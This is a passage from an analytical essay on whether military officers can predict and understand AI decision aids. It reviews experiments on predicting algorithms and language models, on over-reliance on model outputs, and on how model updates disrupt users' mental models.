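Popowski and colleagues showed each of 1,250 people in the United States a feed of political posts from Twitter (now X), ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants were given no description of the algorithm. They studied the feed for at least a minute, with highly ranked posts at the top and low-ranked ones at the bottom. They then practised on ten pairs of new posts, choosing the one the algorithm would rank higher and learning after each pair whether they were right. The test was 30 more pairs without feedback. With two posts to choose from, guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

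| Conditions met | Algorithms | What they ranked by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5 | Likes, recency, severe toxicity, factual tone, writing quality | 79.6% or higher |
| All but availability | 4 | Share of commas, first-person pronouns, odd digits, mentions of time | Just above 60% for mentions of time, 60% or lower for the rest |
| All but compactness | 4 | Mixtures, such as good writing for popular posts and bad writing for unpopular ones | 60% or lower |
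| All but alignment | 4 | Likes or factual tone with random errors, and inaccurate ratings of caring or achievement | Just above 60% for likes with errors, 60% or lower for the rest |
| One or none | 8 | For example, a mixture of grammatical features with random errors | 60% or lower |

Average accuracy was 85% for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the other 20. Accuracy for each of the five was above 61.6%, the highest among the other 20. Meeting all three conditions together had a statistically significant effect, but no single condition or pair of conditions did.

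One of the five predictable algorithms used GPT-4o to rate writing quality. Nobody could follow its calculations, but people could predict its ratings because they can already recognize good writing. They couldn't predict the comma algorithm, which a beginner could program in a few minutes, because they didn't think of commas.

People who found the rule could apply it easily. Participants who described the algorithm completely correctly averaged 97.5% on the predictions, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong. Only 133 people described their algorithm completely or closely, and 125 of them had one of the five predictable algorithms. When the ranking did not depend on likes, views or other measures of popularity, 44% of participants still thought it did.

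Officers on a course don't have to discover the aid's rules themselves, because an instructor can explain them. For example, an instructor can make an obscure fact available by telling them in one sentence that the river-crossing aid reads only the status line of a road report. Compactness and alignment are harder to teach, since they depend on what the officers already know and on how the aid was built.

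### How far the claim holds

Popowski and colleagues decided in advance that five of the 25 algorithms met all three conditions, and those five were the most predictable. If the labels were unrelated to predictability, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 53,000.

However, the "if" half of the claim is partly true by definition, because a person who has found the right concept and applies it as the algorithm does can hardly predict its outputs wrongly. The experiment's main contribution is showing that many people can find such a concept within minutes, from examples alone.

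The "only if" half of the theory has weaker support. In an earlier version of the experiment, people did significantly better than chance at predicting an algorithm that divided likes by views, which the researchers had classed as not compact. Many of them were using other rules that happened to give the same answers as the algorithm for those posts. In a follow-up, scores fell when the researchers chose posts for which those rules gave different answers from the algorithm. The researchers then dropped the algorithm from the main experiment, partly because it was unclear whether a combination of two features counts as compact. This was reasonable, but it removed a case that had counted against the theory.

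Lage and colleagues' participants could see the rules, and they also coped with lists that had no single concept behind them. Popowski and colleagues' participants had to discover the rules. The three conditions therefore seem to describe which aids people can work out from examples, and are less informative about which aids people can predict when they can see the rules.

Ranking posts also differs from ranking plans. Each test pair combined a post from the algorithm's top eighth with one from its bottom eighth. A competent staff gives the commander several reasonable plans, and it is much harder to predict which of two good plans an aid will prefer. The posts were all about politics, and many of the features that mattered, such as likes and dates, appeared on every post. A plan must satisfy several demands at once, which makes it look more like the mixtures that people failed to predict.

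An experienced planner may still combine those demands into one idea, since water, roads and enemy positions all bear on whether the force can cross safely. The river-crossing aid is therefore probably available and compact for a trained officer. It is also aligned most of the time, though not in cases such as the destroyed bridge and the nine-hour-old enemy report. Popowski and colleagues found that people regularly kept using rules that were right only about 70% of the time. An officer who thinks the aid reasons like a planner will be right more often than that, and will have little reason to look for the exceptions.

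### Forecasting whether a language model will be right

Language models do so many different tasks that no single concept covers their behaviour. Researchers have often asked people to predict only whether the model will answer a question correctly.

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game in which players read a question and gave the probability that GPT-4, as it was at its launch, would get it right. Players were scored by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The results page lists players' average loss for 28 questions, and on 26 of them it was worse than 0.69. Players did well on the question about the capital of France, but their average loss was 2.2 on whether GPT-4 could find the best move in noughts and crosses.

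Those averages make people look wrong more often than they were, because log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily. A player who gave a 0.1% chance to what happened would have a loss of 6.9 on that question. The players also chose to take part, and some questions involved unusual tasks, such as drawing a flag or decoding a program. The game is better evidence of overconfidence than of how well people predict ordinary answers.

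Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form such forecasts. People estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then estimated the chance again. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other.

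To compare eight real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate how people revise their expectations, then checked those expectations against each model's answers. GPT-4 matched expectations best when unexpected successes and unexpected failures counted equally, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When the scoring suited someone who would use a model only if at least 99% sure of its answer, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first at 0.392. This reversal is only suggestive because the gap is small and the expectations were simulated.

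They explain this by imagining two models, one that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all mathematics, and so end up with more wrong answers even though the model is more capable. Similarly, a decision aid that plans a difficult river crossing well might fail at an easy one, and few commanders would check the easy one.

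People seem to predict each other better than they predict AI systems. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*, an article about Vafa and colleagues' work, reports that participants were good at judging whether a person who had answered one question correctly would answer a related one correctly, but much worse at judging this for a language model. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* found a similar difference for economic choices. People projected their own preferences onto other people about as much as onto GPT-4o, but predicted the other people's choices far more accurately. A commander's experience of judging subordinates may therefore be a poor guide to judging a decision aid.

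The models in these studies are now old, and Carlini warns that newer ones probably behave differently. The scores are out of date, but later work has again found that people generalize too broadly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already found that people expect an AI's abilities at different tasks to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed in advance and differed between tasks. For every ten points higher that people rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next task was three to four points higher.

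Participants also learned slowly. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. If a run of good answers justified raising an estimate from 60% to 80%, a typical participant would raise it to only about 70%. An officer who starts with too much confidence in an aid may therefore need to see more bad recommendations than expected before losing that confidence.

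Carrying expectations over from one task to another is risky because a model's performance can vary a great deal within one subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) compared different prediction tasks from the same dataset and found very large differences in model performance that broad expertise in the subject did not explain. For an aid built on a language model, a tester should ask separately about roads, enemy positions and supplies, even if all three appear in the same report.

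Better explanations may help people judge an AI's answer after they see it. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments in which 301 people considered AI answers to sets of 40 questions. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) reports that people's confidence matched the model's accuracy more closely when its explanations reflected its internal confidence. That would help a commander judge a recommendation, but it doesn't show that the commander could have predicted the recommendation.

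### The ceiling set by randomness

If an aid gives its most common answer in 85% of repeated runs on the same input, the best strategy is to predict that answer every time, and nobody can expect to score above 85%. When the aid is more consistent in some cases than in others, the ceiling is an average:

> ceiling = the average, over all test cases, of the share of runs that give the most common answer

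Suppose a test has 20 cases. In ten of them the aid always gives the same recommendation, and in the other ten it gives its most common one 70% of the time. The ceiling on expected accuracy is (10 × 100% + 10 × 70%) / 20, or 85%, which is 17 of the 20 cases. On any one test, an officer who knows the aid's most common answer to every case may score higher or lower by luck. If the tester scores each prediction against a single run, that officer will get fewer than 17 right about 35% of the time.

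The tester can avoid this by running each case many times and counting the most common answer as correct, which raises the ceiling to 100%. But the new score measures how well people predict the aid's usual behaviour, and a commander acts on a single recommendation, which may be unusual. The tester should therefore report the ceiling along with the score.

Published consistency figures can't always be used to calculate a ceiling on how accurately people can predict an aid. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated how likely learners were to get the next step of a problem right. The correlation between repeated runs was about 0.77, which the paper calls high. But that correlation doesn't determine how often two estimates for the same step would fall on opposite sides of a threshold, so an aid that turned the estimates into recommendations might contradict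 itself often or hardly ever. The tester has to measure how often the recommendation itself changes.

Randomness also makes an aid harder to learn. When Popowski and colleagues ranked posts by likes, people predicted the order very well. When they randomly swapped some of the posts, accuracy fell to just above 60%. Part of that drop was unavoidable because nobody could have predicted the swaps, but people also gave up on correct ideas. One participant, whose algorithm ranked factual posts first with random errors, guessed that it separated news from opinion, then abandoned the idea when it didn't match the rankings.

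### Aids that know better than the commander

Even a perfectly consistent aid can be hard to predict if it improves on the commander's judgement, because it must sometimes recommend something the commander did not expect. If the commander can foresee every recommendation, the aid saves time but adds no new judgement.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of uncertainty "Vingean", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play just as well by making those moves. A spectator can't predict the moves but can still be confident about who will win.

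*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives some evidence that better models are less like people in which problems they get right and wrong. On a set of everyday reasoning problems, people were right 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. The model whose pattern of successes and failures best matched people's, gemma-4-12b, was right only 61% of the time. Officers who predict an aid's output from their own judgement would probably predict less accurately as the aid improved.

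The US Air Force has tested decision aids that produce more solutions than a commander could predict. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two companies' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in one hour during experiments in 2025, or about 300 per problem. The systems also ranked the solutions, so a commander could start at the top.

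In another Air Force test, 97% of the AI systems' plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans that military personnel produced in an average of 19 minutes. If each figure is the share of problems with a sound plan, the AI had a sound plan and the people did not on at least 49% of the problems. Anyone who predicted that the AI would choose the human plan would have been wrong on all of those. But the problems were hypothetical, and Collins takes the figures from press reports and does not say who judged the plans.

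Hill and Blair (2025), who are connected with the US Army, argue in *Alien Oracles* that the more creative an AI's strategic advice is, the harder it will be for commanders to understand. Their main example is a surprising move by AlphaGo, an AI that plays the board game Go, in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought the move was a mistake, but it proved decisive. Hill and Blair say commanders will have to choose between acting on advice they don't fully understand and rejecting it, at the risk of losing to an enemy who accepts such advice.

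Hill and Blair's examples come from games, where the result soon shows whether a strange move was good. A commander may not find out whether a strange plan is good until people have died. Hill and Blair propose giving the same problem to several independently developed AIs, accepting the recommendations the AIs agree on, and referring disagreements to a person. Agreement can mislead if the systems share a weakness, as when Poché and colleagues' language models apparently made the same mistakes as the classifiers they were predicting. The method also works least well for the advice Hill and Blair most want to use. If only one system finds a brilliant plan, the others will disagree, and the plan will go to a commander who can't understand it.

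The dilemma is less severe for aids that are useful without being original. An aid that applies the commander's own criteria to 300 plans can prevent mistakes caused by fatigue or a forgotten report, even if the commander could have predicted each result with enough time. An aid may also have information that the commander has not seen yet. Its recommendation will then surprise the commander, who could have predicted it from the same reports.

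### Predicting at a coarser level

A commander who can't predict the exact plan may still be able to predict something important about it, much as the chess spectator predicts the winner. Suppose a new version of the river-crossing aid writes and ranks 300 complete plans, each with a route, a timetable and an order of march. A tester could ask about four things that don't require predicting a whole plan.

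| What the officer predicts | Example question | How the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Which option ranks first | Which of these three plans will the aid rank highest? | Read the ranking |
| Which constraint the plan will respect | Will the top plan keep every vehicle off roads listed as closed? | Compare the route with the road reports |
| Which input it ignores | Would the top plan change if this enemy report were two days older? | Change the date and run the aid again |
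| When it will be unsure | In which of these five cases will the top plan use different crossings on different runs? | Run each case 20 times |

For the last question, the tester should not rely on the aid's stated confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), language models estimated their chance of completing each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it, and every model was overconfident. Most models' estimates were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they wouldn't. An aid's stated confidence may therefore help an officer decide which recommendations to check first, even if the percentages are too high.

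A question about ignored inputs might read as follows.

> Water level: low at both crossings.
> Northern road: status "closed". Remark from one hour ago: "Mines cleared. All vehicles may pass."
> Southern road: status "open".
> Enemy: none reported near either crossing.
>
> Will any of the aid's ten highest-ranked plans use the northern road?

The answer is no, because the new version still reads only the status line. An officer who thinks it reads the remarks will answer yes. An officer who answers no for the right reason knows that the aid has left out a usable road, and can have the status corrected before choosing a plan.

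An officer might also answer no by guessing, or because the road is listed as closed. So the tester should pair this question with the destroyed-bridge case, where the aid's top plans do use the northern road. An officer who expects the aid to read the remarks will get both cases wrong, while one who guesses will get both right only a quarter of the time.

Coarse questions are easier to answer correctly by guessing than exact ones, so a test that uses coarse questions needs more of them. They can also miss important gaps in understanding. An officer might know that the aid avoids closed roads but not foresee that its top plan sends the fuel trucks across first. The tester should choose questions where a wrong expectation would change the commander's decision.

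These predictions are most useful when the aid recommends something the commander did not expect. Suppose the aid ranks the southern crossing first, but every planner on the staff prefers the northern one. A commander who knows that the aid does not account for the age of enemy reports can check the dates of those reports before considering whether the southern crossing is better.

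## Whether correct predictions show understanding

A commander who checks the dates of enemy reports knows something about why the aid makes its recommendations. A prediction test doesn't measure that knowledge directly. Whether a good score shows understanding depends partly on what understanding is.

### The argument that they do

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argued that a good explanation lets people answer "what if things had been different" questions. It identifies factors and shows how altering them would have changed the outcome. The alteration has to be what Woodward called an intervention, a change that affects the outcome only through that factor. A falling barometer predicts storms well, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. The reading therefore doesn't explain the storm, whereas the drop in air pressure can.

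*Dissecting Explanatory Power* (2010), by Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski, applies the idea behind Woodward's theory of explanation to understanding. It treats understanding as the ability to draw correct what-if inferences, which a person can lack even when they feel they understand. Understanding grows with the number and importance of the what-if questions a person can answer. An officer who knows what the aid would recommend if the northern road closed understands the aid a little, and understands it better if they also know what it would recommend if the enemy report were two days older.

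If understanding an AI system means being able to predict how its output would change if its input changed, then counterfactual items measure understanding directly, because operators make those predictions when they answer. Forward items, in which operators predict the output for a given input, are a less direct measure because operators can often answer them without knowing which part of the input matters.

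Alison Hills asks for more in *Understanding Why* (2016). On her account, someone who understands why a thing is so has correct beliefs about it and about the reason for it, and also has six abilities. Suppose the aid recommends south because the only enemy company is near the northern crossing. An officer who understands this recommendation can:

- follow someone else's explanation of it
- explain it in his own words
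- work out "south" from the enemy report
- work out the recommendation in a similar case, such as one with the company in the south
- name the enemy report as the reason when told the recommendation
- name the reason for the recommendation in a similar case.

Prediction tests measure only the two abilities that involve reasoning from the reports to the recommendation. To measure the others, a tester would also have to ask for explanations.

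AI researchers mostly work with the narrower account. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) treats forward and counterfactual tasks as tests of whether users have an accurate mental model. On its Alignment Science Blog, the AI company Anthropic judges explanations of a language model's behaviour by whether they help someone predict what the model will do with related inputs. It uses this test because the true causes of the behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them.

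*Rules or Weights?* also distinguishes how well a person's predictions match the AI's outputs from how well they match the explanation method's estimate of those outputs. An officer whose course taught a simplified account of the aid may predict exactly what that account implies and still be wrong about what the aid will do.

### Predicting without understanding

Held-out cases make it hard for an officer to pass the test from memory. Counterfactual items make it harder, because the tester has changed the case in a way the officer hasn't seen.

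Correlates are harder to deal with. Suppose engineers survey each road shortly before they list it as open. An officer notices that the aid usually recommends the crossing whose road was surveyed most recently, and predicts well from the survey dates, which the aid doesn't use. Held-out cases won't reveal this as long as the engineers keep to their routine. A tester can reveal it with a counterfactual item that changes only the survey date, because the officer will predict a new recommendation when the aid's recommendation stays the same. To write that item, the tester has to think of survey dates, so it's a good idea to ask some officers how they made their predictions first.

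An operator can answer some counterfactual items correctly without knowing how the system works. Similarly, anyone who can tell the time can predict what a clock will show in three hours, and what it would show if someone moved the hands forward ten minutes, but most of these people couldn't say what would happen if a gear lost a tooth.

On Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's view, such a person understands part of the clock, and a tester who wants to know whether they understand its mechanism has to ask about it. For the river-crossing aid, the tester might ask what it would recommend if its connection to the engineers' database failed and it kept using yesterday's road reports. An officer who has only learned how recommendations follow from reports may not know that this can happen.

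A person might also predict the aid correctly because he happens to think as it does, much as the language models in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* seemed to share a classifier's mistakes. An officer who weighed roads and enemies exactly as the aid does would get every counterfactual item right by deciding each case for himself. He would not know that the aid's habits were unusual, and might be unable to name any of them. On Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's account, it is hard to deny that he understands the aid, but Hills could deny it because the officer can't explain anything. In practice, few people will think so much like an aid, and cases where they disagree with it will reveal the difference.

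| How the officer predicts | Held-out forward items | Counterfactual items |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers past cases | Mostly fails | Fails |
| Uses a correlate | Passes | Fails if the tester changes the correlate alone |
| Knows how outputs follow from inputs, but not how the aid works | Passes | Passes unless the tester asks about the workings |
| Happens to decide as the aid does | Passes | Passes |

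Explanations can also leave users with false beliefs about a model. Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue in a position paper, *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, that people who receive an incomplete explanation of a language model fill the gaps from their own knowledge of language. The result can be what they call "untruthful rationalization", an account that satisfies the user but misdescribes the model. They think this can happen even with an accurate explanation, if it conflicts with a belief the user won't give up. The paper offers a thought experiment but no data on how often any of this happens. An officer who believed such an account would still predict the aid's output correctly wherever the account and the aid agree.

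### Understanding without predicting

An engineer can write down the equations that govern a double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another, and still be unable to predict where it will be after a minute of vigorous swinging. Any error in measuring the starting position, however small, grows until the forecast is useless. A machine that draws lottery balls is even simpler to understand, and its designer can't predict the numbers either.

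Both people would fail a forward test, and they would also fail a counterfactual test that required exact outputs. But the engineer knows that the pendulum would swing regularly if someone locked the joint between the rods, and the designer knows how the odds would change if someone removed ten balls. Both can answer what-if questions about the kind of behaviour to expect, and an examiner who asks only for particular results will miss this knowledge.

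A person can understand an AI system without being able to predict its outputs. A developer may know how a neural network was trained and how it calculates its output, yet be unable to do the calculation for a new case quickly enough to be useful. Or suppose a river-crossing aid chose at random between two crossings whenever their scores were within a point of each other. An officer who knew this rule would predict those choices no better than one who guessed. A tester could detect that knowledge by asking what would make the recommendation stop varying.

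A low score is weak evidence that an officer does not understand the aid unless the tester knows that someone with full knowledge of it could have scored higher. Failing an officer who understands the aid wastes a good candidate. If the test instead passes an officer who relies on survey dates, it puts a commander in the field who will be confident but wrong when the engineers change their routine.

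### Predicting a model and correcting it

Even an officer who predicts the aid for the right reasons may not notice when it is wrong. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, this gap is the subject of four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The simplest version of the model used two facts about each apartment:

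> price = $350,000 × number of bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment split 1,250 participants into five groups. One group saw this formula, and another saw a longer one with eight facts. Two more groups learned only how many facts the model used, and the fifth had no model. The four groups with a model saw the same details of the same apartments, and the researchers had built the two formulas to give the same rounded prices for nearly all of them. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed its price for each of twelve new ones, saw the model's output, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for.

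People who saw the short formula predicted the model's prices best, as expected. But on the ten ordinary apartments, their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people given an eight-fact model with its formula hidden. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, since it was more accurate than they were.

The last two apartments were odd. One, invented by the researchers, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The short formula prices it at $1,516,000, mostly because of the bathrooms. People who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't, so they did less to correct an estimate that was almost certainly too high. The apartment had no real sale price to check the estimate against, but people without any model valued it lower than all four groups that had one.

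The other odd apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and had sold for $649,000. The short formula gave a price of $1,190,000. The groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price, but the people who saw a formula ended up further from the sale price. People with no model came closest, even though they could not have predicted the model's output.

The first experiment doesn't show that the best predictors were the worst at catching mistakes. Its comparison over the three-bathroom flat grouped together everyone who saw a formula, including the people with the eight-fact formula, who predicted the model's prices worse than any other group. The fourth experiment is better evidence, because it used only the two-fact model and again found that people who saw the formula corrected the model less. But nobody in that experiment had to predict the model's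 output. The claim therefore depends on combining experiments, and on group averages that can't show whether any one person who predicted well also judged badly.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, repeated the original result, but small changes to the procedure removed the harm in the next two. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw the model, and the difference between visible and hidden models disappeared. In the fourth, half of 800 people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the warning gave estimates further from the model's price, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

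Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with detail, so they overlooked the strange layout. They also suspect that predicting the model correctly made people's own estimates worse. People with a black box assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they predicted too low a price. That prediction was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate and probably pulled it down towards a sensible figure, whereas people who had correctly predicted $1.5 million saw that figure instead.

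A pilot for the third experiment gave similar evidence. People who had seen the short formula gave estimates closer to the model's price even before they saw that price, apparently because they had started to price bathrooms as the model did. An officer who practises predicting the aid's outputs might likewise start to judge crossings as the aid does, and then have no independent view to check it against. Deciding before looking at the recommendation should help, as it seems to have done in the third experiment.

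The two-fact model left out the number of bedrooms, which was on everyone's screen. The published version of the study compares this to the old "broken leg" problem. A model may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. The engineer mentioned a fact of this kind when he or she said that the bridge had been destroyed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues add that a person can correct a model's mistake without knowing why the model made it, so a good correction doesn't prove understanding of the model either.

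### Predicting an answer and deciding with its help

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction task with a real decision. Both used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants who received explanations saw four similar meals for half of the photographs and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized for the other half.

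In the prediction task, 183 people saw the correct fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people made the judgement themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 had the recommendation alone and 18 had no help.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
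| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust in the prediction task (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Average trust in the decision task (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Prediction scores did not show that one type of explanation would leave people 15 points worse at overruling a bad recommendation. Trust was no more informative, because people in the decision task trusted the AI more when it gave a list of ingredients, the explanation that helped them less when the AI was wrong.

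Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. A person has to study the AI to predict its output, but can accept its recommendation without reading the explanation. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions, their preferences looked like those from the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention. An officer asked to reason aloud during an examination may therefore work more carefully than they would alone.

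The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, but the prediction scores are still a weak basis for comparison. Participants could see the correct answer, and the AI was right three times in four, so anyone who always predicted that it would be right would have scored about 75%. The average score was 64%, so the test may not have measured much understanding with either type of explanation. Because different people did the two tasks, the study also can't show whether someone who predicts the AI well makes good decisions with its help.

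More recent studies with different designs find the same weakness when people make decisions with AI help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that AI help raised accuracy on visual puzzles from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%. With every form of support, people agreed with correct answers much more often than they recovered from wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Neither study asked people to predict the AI's outputs, but both show that spotting a wrong answer is harder than accepting a right one, so it needs a separate test.

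*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included prediction tasks among five tests of whether written explanations are useful. A model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and two language models were used in place of human readers. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, and they made the language models worse at detecting when unusual inputs had made a forecast unreliable.

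The task the paper calls forward prediction asked how large the forecast's error was, from "small" to "very large". This question is about whether the model is right, and a person could answer it well or badly without being able to predict the forecast itself. The stand-ins also did poorly however much information they had, scoring between 36% and 42% on average, while answering "medium" every time would have scored 48%. Because the study involved no people and the scores were so low, it provides little evidence about how explanations affect officers.

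Decisions are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Baer and colleagues point out that when wrong explanations make a human-AI team less accurate, the cause may be a change in trust rather than in understanding. An officer who distrusts every aid will catch all of this aid's mistakes but also reject its good advice, so the tester has to count both.

### How much a commander needs to understand

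A commander might correctly predict that the system will recommend "north" but be wrong about why. If the recommendation relies on an enemy report that turns out to be a day old, the commander will see no reason to reconsider it, because they don't know the system used that report.

Another commander may know which report mattered and still not know whether north is the right place to cross. The answer depends on the state of the northern bridge, which the aid doesn't check, and on tactics, which a test about the aid doesn't cover. An experienced planner who had never seen the aid might judge the crossing better, just as the people without a model judged the two-bathroom apartment better.

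After the commander predicts "north", the tester can look for both gaps by asking two more questions. The first is which single report, if it were false, would change the recommendation. The second is what the commander would check before ordering the crossing, and what finding would make him overrule the aid. The tester can verify the first answer by running the aid, but experienced planners have to judge the second.

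Some would object that this asks too much, since a decision may not require full understanding. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues this about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. He says that being able to reliably predict how a weapon will behave where they plan to use it may be enough for soldiers to use it responsibly. In his view, they need to know when it will and won't work, but they don't need to know why, just as they don't need to be able to repair it. He thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who design such systems and investigate their faults.

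Wood compares an opaque AI system to a combat dog. Nobody can inspect the dog's reasons, yet its handler can usually tell what it is about to do and when it might misbehave. An animal psychologist may know far more about what drives dogs in general but would probably predict this one less well. Wood also thinks explanations can do harm. Short ones may leave out the factor that matters, and soldiers don't have time for long ones. An army given either kind may conclude that anyone can operate the system without training on it.

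He cites the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner, which killed 290 civilians, as a failure that explanations would not have prevented. He blames overconfidence in the American cruiser's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units.

According to Wood, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense hold the opposing view and treat explainability as a factor in using such systems responsibly. Holland Michel agrees with them.

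The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Holland Michel pointed out that nobody can say in advance exactly what a drone will do in an unmapped tunnel. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier, and that what matters is whether people can predict what the system will do given various inputs. People who can do this can answer what-if questions, so Ylikoski and Kuorikoski would say that Wood's handler understands the system to some degree. Wood's standard also includes knowing when the system will fail, which a test of predicted outputs can leave out completely.

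Wood has more confidence in familiarity than the results for airline pilots and generative AI users justify. His proposal could still work, because neither group had trained alongside one particular system as he recommends. But it suits a weapon or a dog better than a decision aid. A handler soon learns whether the dog made a mistake, while a commander using a decision aid can't compare the crossing he chose with the one he rejected.

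Wood can tell apart six ways his dog Buddy sniffs, and each calls for a different response. If Buddy is looking for somewhere to relieve himself, he needs a patch of grass. If he has smelled food, he needs to be on the lead at once, because the food might be poisonous. Wood has no theory of the dog's brain, but he needs to know why Buddy is sniffing. Similarly, a commander doesn't need to know the aid's code, but has to know whether "north" depends on the road report or the enemy report, because the two are checked differently. Checking the road report means sending an engineer to look at the bridge, while checking the enemy report means finding out where the company is now.

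## When a passed test stops being valid

An officer who predicts "north", names the report behind it and knows what to check has passed a demanding test. But the result describes one person on one day, using one version of the aid on cases a tester chose. All of these may have changed by the time the officer has to order a crossing.

### Conditions the test left out

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), the CSET report that recommends examinations for operators, warns that deep learning systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Militaries also have little combat data for training models, partly because adversaries hide their most valuable capabilities.

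ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, points out that the older Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems follow fixed rules, so engineers can in principle work out what they will do with any input. A system that learned from examples, however, is not reliably predictable outside its training conditions. The officer has also learned from examples, and may generalize differently from the system in new conditions.

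In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's AI detected more cancers than the first human reader in 115,973 past mammograms. When researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the data differed enough from the earlier data that the system's threshold needed recalibrating. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that setting a separate threshold for each of three machines cut the number of mammograms one AI flagged by nearly a third. Neither study asked radiologists to predict the AI, but a radiologist who had learned what it flags at one threshold would probably predict it less well at another. An officer could have the same problem when an aid starts receiving images from a new drone camera.

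In war, an enemy also shapes the inputs. Suppose an officer predicts 57 of 60 test items correctly, or 95%, and all three errors involve old reports of enemy positions. An enemy who discovers that the river-crossing aid treats every report as current can show a company near the northern crossing each morning and withdraw it by noon. The aid will keep recommending south, and the officer will keep failing to predict it. The 95% was an average over the tester's cases, so it won't hold if the enemy keeps producing the kind that the officer gets wrong.

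The best remedy is to draw items from military exercises, where units report late and an opposing force can practise deception. Armies already try out decision aids in these exercises. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes allied forces using ConductorOS, which combines data from many sensors, during the Talisman Sabre exercise in 2025. A tester could save an aid's inputs and recommendations from such an exercise, and the organizers could say afterwards where the opposing force had been. The tester should report scores on these items separately, since they probably show how well operators would predict the aid in wartime better than scores on tidier cases do, although an exercise includes only the deceptions its organizers thought of.

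### Updates to the aid

Retraining can change an aid's outputs while the officer's mental model stays the same. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), using a game in which online workers sorted 150 objects as defective or sound with help from an AI called Marvin. For each object, workers could accept Marvin's answer or pay for a correct one, which cancelled the reward. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

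Halfway through the experiment, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better when the update only removed errors, so that Marvin failed only on small blue squares. When it also introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right, workers did worse than those whose Marvin had never improved. Their results stabilized once they had learned the new pattern of errors, but a commander may not get as many chances to learn it as the workers did.

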